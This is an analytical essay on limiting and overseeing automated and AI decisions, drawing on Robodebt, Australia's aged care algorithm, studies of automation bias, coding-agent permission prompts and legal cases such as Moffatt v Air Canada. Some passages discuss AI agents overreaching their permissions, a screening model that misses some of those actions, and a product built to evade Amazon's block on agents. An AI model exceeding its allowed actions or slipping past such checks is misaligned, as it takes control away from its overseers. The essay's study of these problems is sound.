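A second reading is useful only if it can detect the kind of error that matters. The corrected 737 MAX makes two comparisons. One checks the sensors against each other and can detect false data. In the other, a standby computer repeats the main computer's calculation from the same data, which can reveal a faulty computer but not a faulty sensor. A second AI model that reads the same customer message is like the standby computer. It may catch a mistake in the first model's reasoning, but if the customer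 is lying, both models may rely on the same false information.

The benefits office should cap the number of people who can receive a new debt each week, rather than the amount in pounds, because even a small false debt can ruin a claimant. If the government had held Robodebt to the old manual pace of about 400 reviews a week until tribunals had examined a sample, far fewer people would have received an unlawful debt.

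### The cost of stopping wrongly

A limit that stops a faulty system will sometimes stop a healthy one. Boeing chose a 5.5-degree threshold to allow for the sensors' mechanical tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. A much smaller threshold would have switched MCAS off on ordinary flights, while a much larger one would have let bad readings through. During test flights of the new software, a warning light came on only because the two computers were receiving slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

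Wrongly switching MCAS off does little harm. Leeham News describes the system as useful but unnecessary for flying the plane. Without it, the aircraft wouldn't meet the certification rules, but a crew can finish the flight safely. Boeing could therefore let a shut-off last until landing.

The retailer can estimate its own cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false stop costs $400 in staff time and annoyed customers, and that a serious fault occurs once in ten years. The $20,000 budget reduces the loss from that fault by $205,000, or $20,500 a year, so it pays for itself unless it causes more than 51 false stops a year. Cutting the budget to $10,000 would save only another $1,000 a year, which three more false stops a year would outweigh. Most of the saving comes from the first cap, which the retailer can set comfortably above its busiest normal day.

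Customers can also trigger a stop deliberately. Someone who files 40 false claims for $500 can use up the day's budget and leave everyone else waiting. A possible remedy is to limit each customer as well as the total, just as the market access rule has separate thresholds for each customer and for the firm.

When a limit stops legitimate work, staff need a way to let that work through without removing the limit. The EU trading rules allow a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. If a retailer's refund budget runs out during the January returns rush, a manager could release particular refunds in the same way while the agent stays off.

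The organisation also has to decide what a stop will halt and what it will leave running. The EU rules require a firm to be able to shut down its trading algorithm without creating disorder in the market. At the benefits office, a stop should halt new debts and deductions but leave regular payments running. Staff should practise the stop beforehand. Knight's technicians made their problem worse by trying to repair the router while it was still connected, when disconnecting it would have stopped the loss from growing.

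### AI agents in finance in 2026

Financial regulators have begun to discuss AI that takes actions, but they have said little about capping those actions. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026, describes a draft report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. By this account, the draft warns that it may not be feasible to remedy an agent's unauthorised or mistaken actions, and that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale.

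GOLDAi also describes guidance on model risk that three US banking regulators issued on 17 April 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, and leaves the controls to each bank's wider risk management. The regulators plan to ask for comments on these systems. The rules for brokers are clearer, because the market access rule applies to their orders whatever software produced them. An AI agent that trades through a broker has to meet the same thresholds that Knight's router should have met.

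GOLDAi's founder has a patent pending on a system that authorises each regulated action before an agent can carry it out, and recommends that regulators require such a step. The recommendation is sensible, but authorisation also has to depend on the running total. Knight's orders averaged about 100 shares per trade, and a system that checked each one separately could have approved them all. If the Financial Stability Board is right that people can't monitor agents in real time, a bank also can't rely on noticing problems quickly, and should set each agent's budget at a sum it could afford to lose before anyone notices.

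## Giving a person the power to overrule, and checking that it is used

A cap on total payments doesn't help a claimant whose £1,400 debt is wrong, because a single debt falls well within every limit. She needs a person who can override the software's result. Organisations often point to such a person when they defend an automated system. This protection fails if the person has no power to change the result, as happened in Australian aged care, or has the power but approves everything anyway.

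### An official who could not change the result

Support at Home is an Australian programme that funds help for older people living in their own homes. It began on 1 November 2025 under a new Aged Care Act. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a funding level, and a separate one sets the person's priority. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. HelloCare (2025) reported that the department insisted it wasn't AI. Even so, fixed rules can remove an official's judgement as completely as a neural network can.

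By law, an official called an assessment delegate decides the funding level. But guidance from October 2025, published in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), told staff to accept the algorithm's level for ongoing home support. They could not, for example, move somebody from level 3 to level 4. They could still override the tool to recommend a different service, such as end-of-life care or a place in a residential home.

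Senators asked in April 2026 what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, said delegates check that assessors have filled in the tool properly. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* quotes her as saying, "The outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor." By her account, people check the inputs and the algorithm determines the result, although the delegate is legally the decision-maker.

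Assessors had expected more power. An early trial of the tool included an override, and HelloCare cites guidance from May 2025 that let assessors accept or adjust the results. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. That budget came out a year before the guidance.

The department relied on rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets criteria for each funding level, and read it as excluding any level other than the algorithm's. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule doesn't mention overrides. The rule could exclude them without mentioning them if it fixed a single level for every set of facts, but it doesn't contain the whole calculation. In an internal email that October, an official noted that the Rules set out the algorithm's first two layers but not the regression equations in the third, which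 adjusts for complicating factors, so a delegate could not fully check a funding level against the Rules.

### The case for a binding result

The department's main argument is that a binding result treats people consistently. Greg Pugh, who runs the home support division, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs often received very different support, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of approved home care packages were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 per cent. Differences in need are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The budget is limited, so a generous assessor in one town can leave less money for people elsewhere.

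This is a good argument against letting assessors do whatever they like. But the algorithm treats people alike only if their recorded answers are alike. Assessors can type notes about someone's situation, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine warned ministers that the tool captures frailty poorly and misses early nutritional risks, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. Suppose two widowers give the same answers about walking and washing, but one has stopped cooking and is losing weight. If the tool misses this, it will consistently put both men on the same level, even though that level is wrong for one of them.

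The department also had little evidence that the algorithm was ready to decide alone. Consultants at Taylor Fry reviewed data from 22,002 assessments that the department had collected in a 2023 trial, mainly for a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. Their review did not cover whether it performed well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that the tool combines 11 instruments, each with its own error rate, and that no studies show how well such combined assessments predict the services people go on to need.

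The department could have sought consistency without a ban by letting delegates depart from the algorithm with written reasons, comparing their departure rates, and checking a sample of cases from anyone whose rate was unusual. It did plan to monitor overrides from 1 November, but only to find those that broke its guidance. It would then raise these with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts, and this kind of monitoring gives staff a reason never to override.

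### What the reviews changed

An older person who disagrees with a decision has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes account for 541 of the finalised requests, leaving 65 unexplained.

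The department therefore changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or changed, but only 22 per cent of all the requests it finalised. Neither figure is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. The requests may also cover more than funding levels, since Pugh told the April hearing that they concerned decisions by assessment organisations. Some results may also have changed because somebody corrected an answer. The figures do show that a review was worthwhile for many of the people who got one.

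In June 2026 the government began letting aged care assessors correct an error in a completed assessment and run the algorithm again. If the two results differ, the assessor's manager chooses between them, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). This spares people a review of up to 90 days over a typing error. It doesn't help the widower who has stopped cooking, because his assessment has no wrong answer to correct.

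### Parliament and the Ombudsman

On 2 July the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors depart from a result if they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. Such an override can only increase the support a person receives, so the government had some reason to worry about its cost. The minister, Sam Rae, put the cost at A$6 billion to A$11 billion and predicted it would add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls those figures unsubstantiated. The audit office counted about 113,150 people already waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

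Rae offered a narrower remedy, in which a delegate could escalate a case to the head of the department, who could use their own discretion. He expected this to apply to few people. But assessors complete more than 40,000 Support at Home assessments a month, so if delegates escalated even 1 per cent, the head of the department would have to decide more than 400 cases a month.

The next month the Senate went further and voted to scrap automated aged care assessments altogether, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Labor humiliation*. Neither vote gave assessors the power to override. A bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

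The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had announced an inquiry in April, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Existing law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to follow two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and on independent monitoring.

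The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but wasn't sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The department also cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The findings therefore support giving someone the power to correct a result, but they can't show how many people need a correction.

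The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower route for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also promised that an independent review of both algorithms will report in the first half of that year.

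### Reviewers who have the power and defer

Even if Australia restores the override, delegates may not use it. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice "automation bias". Experiments on it have produced more mixed results than the common phrase "rubber stamp" suggests.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people). In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that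 matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants. They didn't defer more to the algorithm than to a human adviser either, and they didn't follow stereotypes. The researchers ran it shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. They suspect the scandal had made officials more alert. These results are mildly encouraging, but they show only that officials treat bad advice much the same whether it comes from an algorithm or a person, not that they catch it.

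*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested oversight more directly. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one the researchers had designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Later interviews found that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and showed a need for guidance on when to override the system.

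*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 528 people who screened job applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Participants who thought poorly of the recommendations could still be influenced by them.

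Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI system's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they can still miss more than half. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

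The design of the task also affects how often people disagree with an AI. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues simulated decisions about defendants' guilt and found that wrong AI advice did more damage when participants saw it before making their own judgement. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a labelling task with 2,784 people. Requiring some of them to supply a correction whenever they marked an AI suggestion as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

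These two results suggest simple changes. The benefits office could ask its officer to record a view of the payslips before the screen shows "overpaid by £1,400". It could also make disagreeing no more work than agreeing. If "confirm" takes one click and "override" requires a 300-word justification and a supervisor's signature, some officers will confirm debts they doubt. The office does need reasons for overrides, to guard against the inconsistency that worried the aged care department, but it can ask for equally short reasons for confirming and overriding.

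### Approval in bulk

People who have no time to read a case can't exercise judgement about it. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PXDX that checked each test or procedure on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the two didn't match, the system passed the claim to one of Cigna's doctors for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

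Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

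Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that the checks took place after treatment, so patients did not go without care. That may be true, but a patient who receives an unexpected bill still suffers a loss. The company also expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so it couldn't rely on appeals to reveal its mistakes. The matching rules may have been right about most of these claims, but the doctors' signatures are no evidence either way, because nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds.

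Coding agents create the same pressure on a smaller scale, since they may stop dozens of times a day to ask for permission to run a command or edit a file. People approve so many harmless requests that they stop reading them, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests.

Users approve 93 per cent of these commands, so most of their attention goes to requests that didn't need it. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic responded by having a second model screen the agent's actions and block the ones it classifies as dangerous. That screen missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions in which an agent had overreached, so it can reduce interruptions but doesn't replace the gate.

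Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used it for hundreds of sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. This approach works for changes that a programmer can undo, but it works badly for a payment or a deleted database because the interruption comes after the damage.

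The retailer should therefore ask its employees to review only a few refunds and give them time for each one. If the refund agent sends an employee every payment over $20, she may have 600 to review in a day, which leaves less than a minute for each. If it sends only payments over $200 and any that don't match the warehouse's records, she may have 40, which leaves her time to open the photographs.

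### When overrides make decisions worse

Overriding an algorithm more often can make decisions worse. When American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, many see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the person will miss court or commit another crime. They are free to ignore the estimate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made override decisions no better than random.

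The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. The researchers therefore compared judges who handled similar cases but released different shares of defendants. Their estimates depend on that method and on a narrow definition of accuracy, which leaves out the harm that detention does to the defendant. The result still casts serious doubt on the assumption that a human check must improve decisions.

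Overrides can also be unfair. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. This supports the Australian department's fear that discretion brings back unequal treatment.

There is also evidence that people can catch a system's errors. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. They see a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's risk of later entering foster care. A technical fault made the system display wrong scores for some children, which let researchers compare the score each worker saw with the one the system should have shown. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that workers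 were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault, and even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

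Information most likely explains the difference between these cases. The call workers had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, so they knew things that the score left out. The bail study fits this explanation, because the 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm appeared to make more use of relevant information that it didn't have. The other judges reacted more strongly to conspicuous facts.

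An organisation should therefore give override power to somebody who can get information the system doesn't have. An employee who reads the same customer message as the refund agent may catch some careless errors, but an officer at the benefits office who phones the claimant's employer can find out what the claimant earned each fortnight. By this measure, Australia's assessors were good candidates for override power, because they had often spent up to three hours with the person whose funding they couldn't change.

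### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that laws requiring a human reviewer can do harm. The 41 policies he surveyed from around the world assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, he writes, but experimental evidence suggests that people generally can't. The requirement then lets a government use a system that it could not otherwise defend. It also shifts blame onto a junior reviewer and away from the officials who bought the system and the company that built it.

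Cigna's signatures and the Australian delegate both fit this argument. In each case, the organisation could name a qualified person who was formally involved in every decision, but that person hardly affected the result.

Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. A democratic body would then have to approve the plan.

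Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop*. They agree that law often adds a person without considering what that person can do, but correcting errors is only one possible reason to include one. A person can also give reasons, treat the claimant with respect, take responsibility or slow down a process that should not be fast. A reviewer who rarely improves accuracy may still be worth having for one of these purposes, if the law specifies which one and gives the reviewer what they need to fulfil it.

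Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, asks how institutions can guard against overseers who may be incompetent or biased. Laux draws on how democracies treat office-holders, who have to justify their decisions, hold limited mandates and face checks by others.

These replies weaken the conclusion that oversight rules are useless, but Green's demand for evidence still stands. The demand is modest, since an agency could meet it before launch by giving 20 officers a few hundred old cases, some with wrong outputs, and counting how many of the wrong outputs they correct. If they correct almost none, the agency should not tell the public that an official checks every decision. The claimant may still have a right to be heard by that official, but the agency would need another way to reduce errors.

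### A reviewer with duties: the passenger-records case

The EU's highest court has set out what a human check must include when computers screen airline passengers. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records to a police unit in each member state. The unit's computers compare the records with databases and with criteria that describe suspicious travel patterns. A match can lead the police to question or search a passenger. The directive requires a person to review each match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it on.

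A Belgian human-rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. In its 2022 judgment (C-817/19), the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, partly because the automated comparison made so many mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of every six people it had flagged were false matches.

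The court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules. The units must set objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated process discriminated. The units must also keep records so that others can check that the review was lawful. When the human and automated results differ, the authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the human one. They may not base a decision that seriously affects a passenger on automated processing alone.

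The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention and review. They reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, an individual review of that match may be pointless. A reviewer who sees only "high risk" can't check whether the criteria fit the passenger. France's Constitutional Council had reached a similar conclusion about self-revising algorithms.

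The ruling applies to passenger records, where the intrusion is large and affects millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. It doesn't require a retailer to write review criteria for $60 refunds. But it answers part of Green's objection by making oversight depend on things an outsider can verify, such as written criteria and records of each review.

### Estimating how many errors the overrides catch

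An organisation can test its oversight by comparing the share of outputs that are wrong with the share that people override. Suppose 10 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong and reviewers override 0.5 per cent. Out of 10,000 outputs, 1,000 are wrong and reviewers change 50. Even if all 50 changes correct errors, reviewers are correcting 5 per cent of the errors, and the other 950 wrong results go ahead.

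In general, let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, v the share that reviewers override, and q the share of overrides that turn a wrong result into a right one. Then

share of errors corrected = q × v / w,

which can't be more than v / w. If only 60 per cent of the overrides in the example are good ones, reviewers correct 3 per cent of the errors.

The same 50 overrides can also create errors. If each case has only two possible results, such as "refund" and "don't refund", overriding a right answer produces a wrong one. In the example, 30 overrides correct a wrong result and 20 replace a right one, so wrong results fall from 1,000 to 990. If q is below one half, the overrides make the system less accurate, as most of the bail judges' overrides may have done. A low override rate is therefore a reason to look more closely at the reviewers and the system, not to order more overrides.

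The organisation knows v from its records, but it has to estimate w. It can have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the output, and with more time and evidence than usual. If they find 40 errors in 400 cases, the true error rate is probably between about 7 and 13 per cent. With an override rate of 0.5 per cent, reviewers can then be correcting at most about 4 to 7 per cent of errors. The sample is too small to measure the system's accuracy precisely, but it is enough to show that reviewers miss nearly all errors.

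The passenger-records figures show how the override rate compares with the error rate when a check works. If five out of six matches are false, reviewers should reject at least 83 per cent of them. A unit that confirmed half its matches would be failing, even though a 50 per cent override rate would seem high almost anywhere else.

The full calculation isn't yet possible for Australia's aged care algorithm, because nobody has measured its error rate. Officials told senators that of 212,549 people assessed since November, only 0.5 per cent had asked for a review. This is weak evidence that the other 99.5 per cent had the right result. Many applicants are frail, some may not know that an algorithm set their level, and they couldn't easily tell what the right level would have been. By early June the department had changed 132 decisions, about 0.06 per cent of those assessments. If the algorithm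 were wrong about 2 per cent of people, it would have made about 4,250 errors, and reviews would have corrected at most about 3 per cent of them.

The calculation doesn't help when people override more often than the system errs. Users of Anthropic's coding agent refuse about 7 per cent of its requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, v / w is about 70, so the formula sets no limit on the share of dangerous requests they catch. They could be catching all of them, or they could be refusing 70 harmless requests in every thousand and approving the dangerous one.

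Planted errors can show how often officers catch mistakes. Airports similarly insert images of guns and knives into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. The benefits office could add 60 cases with known mistakes to its officers' queues over several months. If an officer confirmed one, the office would intercept it before a letter went out. If officers catch 12 of the 60, their detection rate is about 20 per cent. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, such as a debt based on averaged income, because catching absurd errors wouldn't show whether officers catch realistic ones.

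If officers miss most of the planted cases, the office should first check whether they had the time and information to find the mistakes. An officer who has three minutes and no payslips can't detect a false average. If officers had enough time and information but still confirmed the debts, the office could hide the software's figure until they have done their own calculation, then plant another 60 cases and compare the results. Until detection improves, the office should stop the software from proposing debts based on averaged income, because officers are confirming most of the false ones.

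## Answering for the action: responsibility, records and reversal

Some wrong refunds and debts will get past both the gate and the officer. The person who loses money then needs to find someone who is legally responsible, and who must be able to show what happened and put it right.

### Whose act it is

Private law usually treats what software does as the act of whoever uses it. The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review, but treats the program as a tool. If a café's computer orders more coffee when stock runs low, the café has placed the order.

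Section 14, which Minnesota enacted as Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A person can also contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase. A company therefore can't escape a contract merely because no human agreed to it. But the section leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so it doesn't settle whether the company must honour a price that its software got wrong.

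Section 10 protects people from some of their own mistakes. For example, a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 10 can cancel the order if the seller's program gave her no chance to correct the number. She must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A seller has no such right when its own program makes the mistake and must rely on the general law of mistake, which may help if the buyer had reason to know of the error.

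In 2024, the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract agreed on another procedure (UNCITRAL, 2025). The user can't avoid this just because the result was unexpected. Under Article 10, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

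Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the refund agent offers a customer £4,000 for her cracked £40 kettle. The offer is the retailer's, but she must realise that nobody at the company expected it, so she can't insist on the money. An offer of £55 might well bind the retailer, because she could reasonably take the extra £15 as an apology.

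Businesses can also settle some of this in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved the terms when the two circulated them in May.

### A promise by a chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, and the airline rejected his claim.

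Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

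The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. That is narrower than finding that the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules, and a company that had taken more care might win. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But it was surely right to treat the chatbot's statement as Air Canada's own. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility for its least reliable information by moving it into a chatbot.

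### What the programmer knew

Attribution is harder when the law depends on what somebody knew. In April 2017 the trading firm B2C2 was using a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Quoine had failed to update some of its systems after a change, so its own software lost the outside price data it used to create orders, and few orders were left on the exchange. B2C2's programmer had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when it had too little market data. When Quoine's software automatically closed two other customers' positions, it bought ether for them at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

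Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had known this, which would have made the contracts void. But no human at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal instead examined what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades, because the program did only what he had written it to do. In particular, they asked whether he had expected that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price. He had not, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

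Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought any reasonable trader who learned the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, and he wouldn't have let B2C2 keep the gain just because a computer had made the trade.

The majority's test works for a program whose author chose the price, but it works poorly for a language model because nobody who built the model chose the words "refund £4,000". Article 8 of the UN model law avoids part of this problem by relying on what each party could reasonably have expected or known. However, it doesn't specify when to judge a party whose own software accepts the deal in a millisecond. For AI agents, it seems better to follow Mance's approach and treat the company as knowing what a reasonable employee would have seen in the transaction.

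Quoine also lost because, under its terms, a completed order was irreversible. A company needs the legal power to undo its software's actions as well as to carry them out, and it should reserve that power when it writes the contract.

### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon sued in November, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against hacking.

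In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon an injunction, finding that an agent's continued access to a website may be unlawful after the website has prohibited it, even if the user gave permission (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect and set it aside on 4 August.

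The appeal judges held that Perplexity had probably never "accessed" Amazon's computers, not that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) attributes the finding on access to the product's design, in which the customer's browser sent the requests and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. So it was the customer who gained access, with the assistant as her tool. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers. The law firm Shumaker adds that courts still have to work out whose knowledge and intent count when a statute depends on them, which is the problem the Singapore judges faced.

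The judges kept the ruling narrow, stating that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and in a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate its users through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin,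 2026). If those servers did communicate with Amazon's, the reasoning about who gained access would lose its factual basis. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

Contract law suits this dispute better than hacking law does. Under the attenuation rule, a customer can pass on only the authority she has. If her agreement with Amazon lets her shop but forbids her to send an unauthorised agent, her permission makes the purchases hers, but it doesn't give the agent a right to enter. But few people read such terms. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, worries that people could accidentally face serious legal exposure unless they check every service they visit. Amazon could also use its terms to keep out rival shopping assistants, so legislators have good reason to limit such terms.

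### What a record must prove

Suppose an auditor asks the retailer why it paid $120 on order 7731, the coffee grinder. An ordinary activity log contains one line, showing that at 10:06 a call made with key R-12 successfully refunded $120 to the card ending 4417. This proves that something holding the key made the payment, but not that anybody had given it the right to do so.

Bucci and Lu argue that a record should state what authority the system asserted and under what conditions, so that a reviewer can trace the action back through each delegation to the principal. For the grinder, the two kinds of record would compare as follows.

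| Link | Activity log | Record of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Missing | "Refund due", with the model's version and the message it read |
| Rule | Missing | Root policy, and operational policy version 17 |
| Evidence | Missing | Signed statements on the order, the customer's login and the parcel |
| Grant | A valid key | Permission for this refund only, issued at 10:05 and used at 10:06 |
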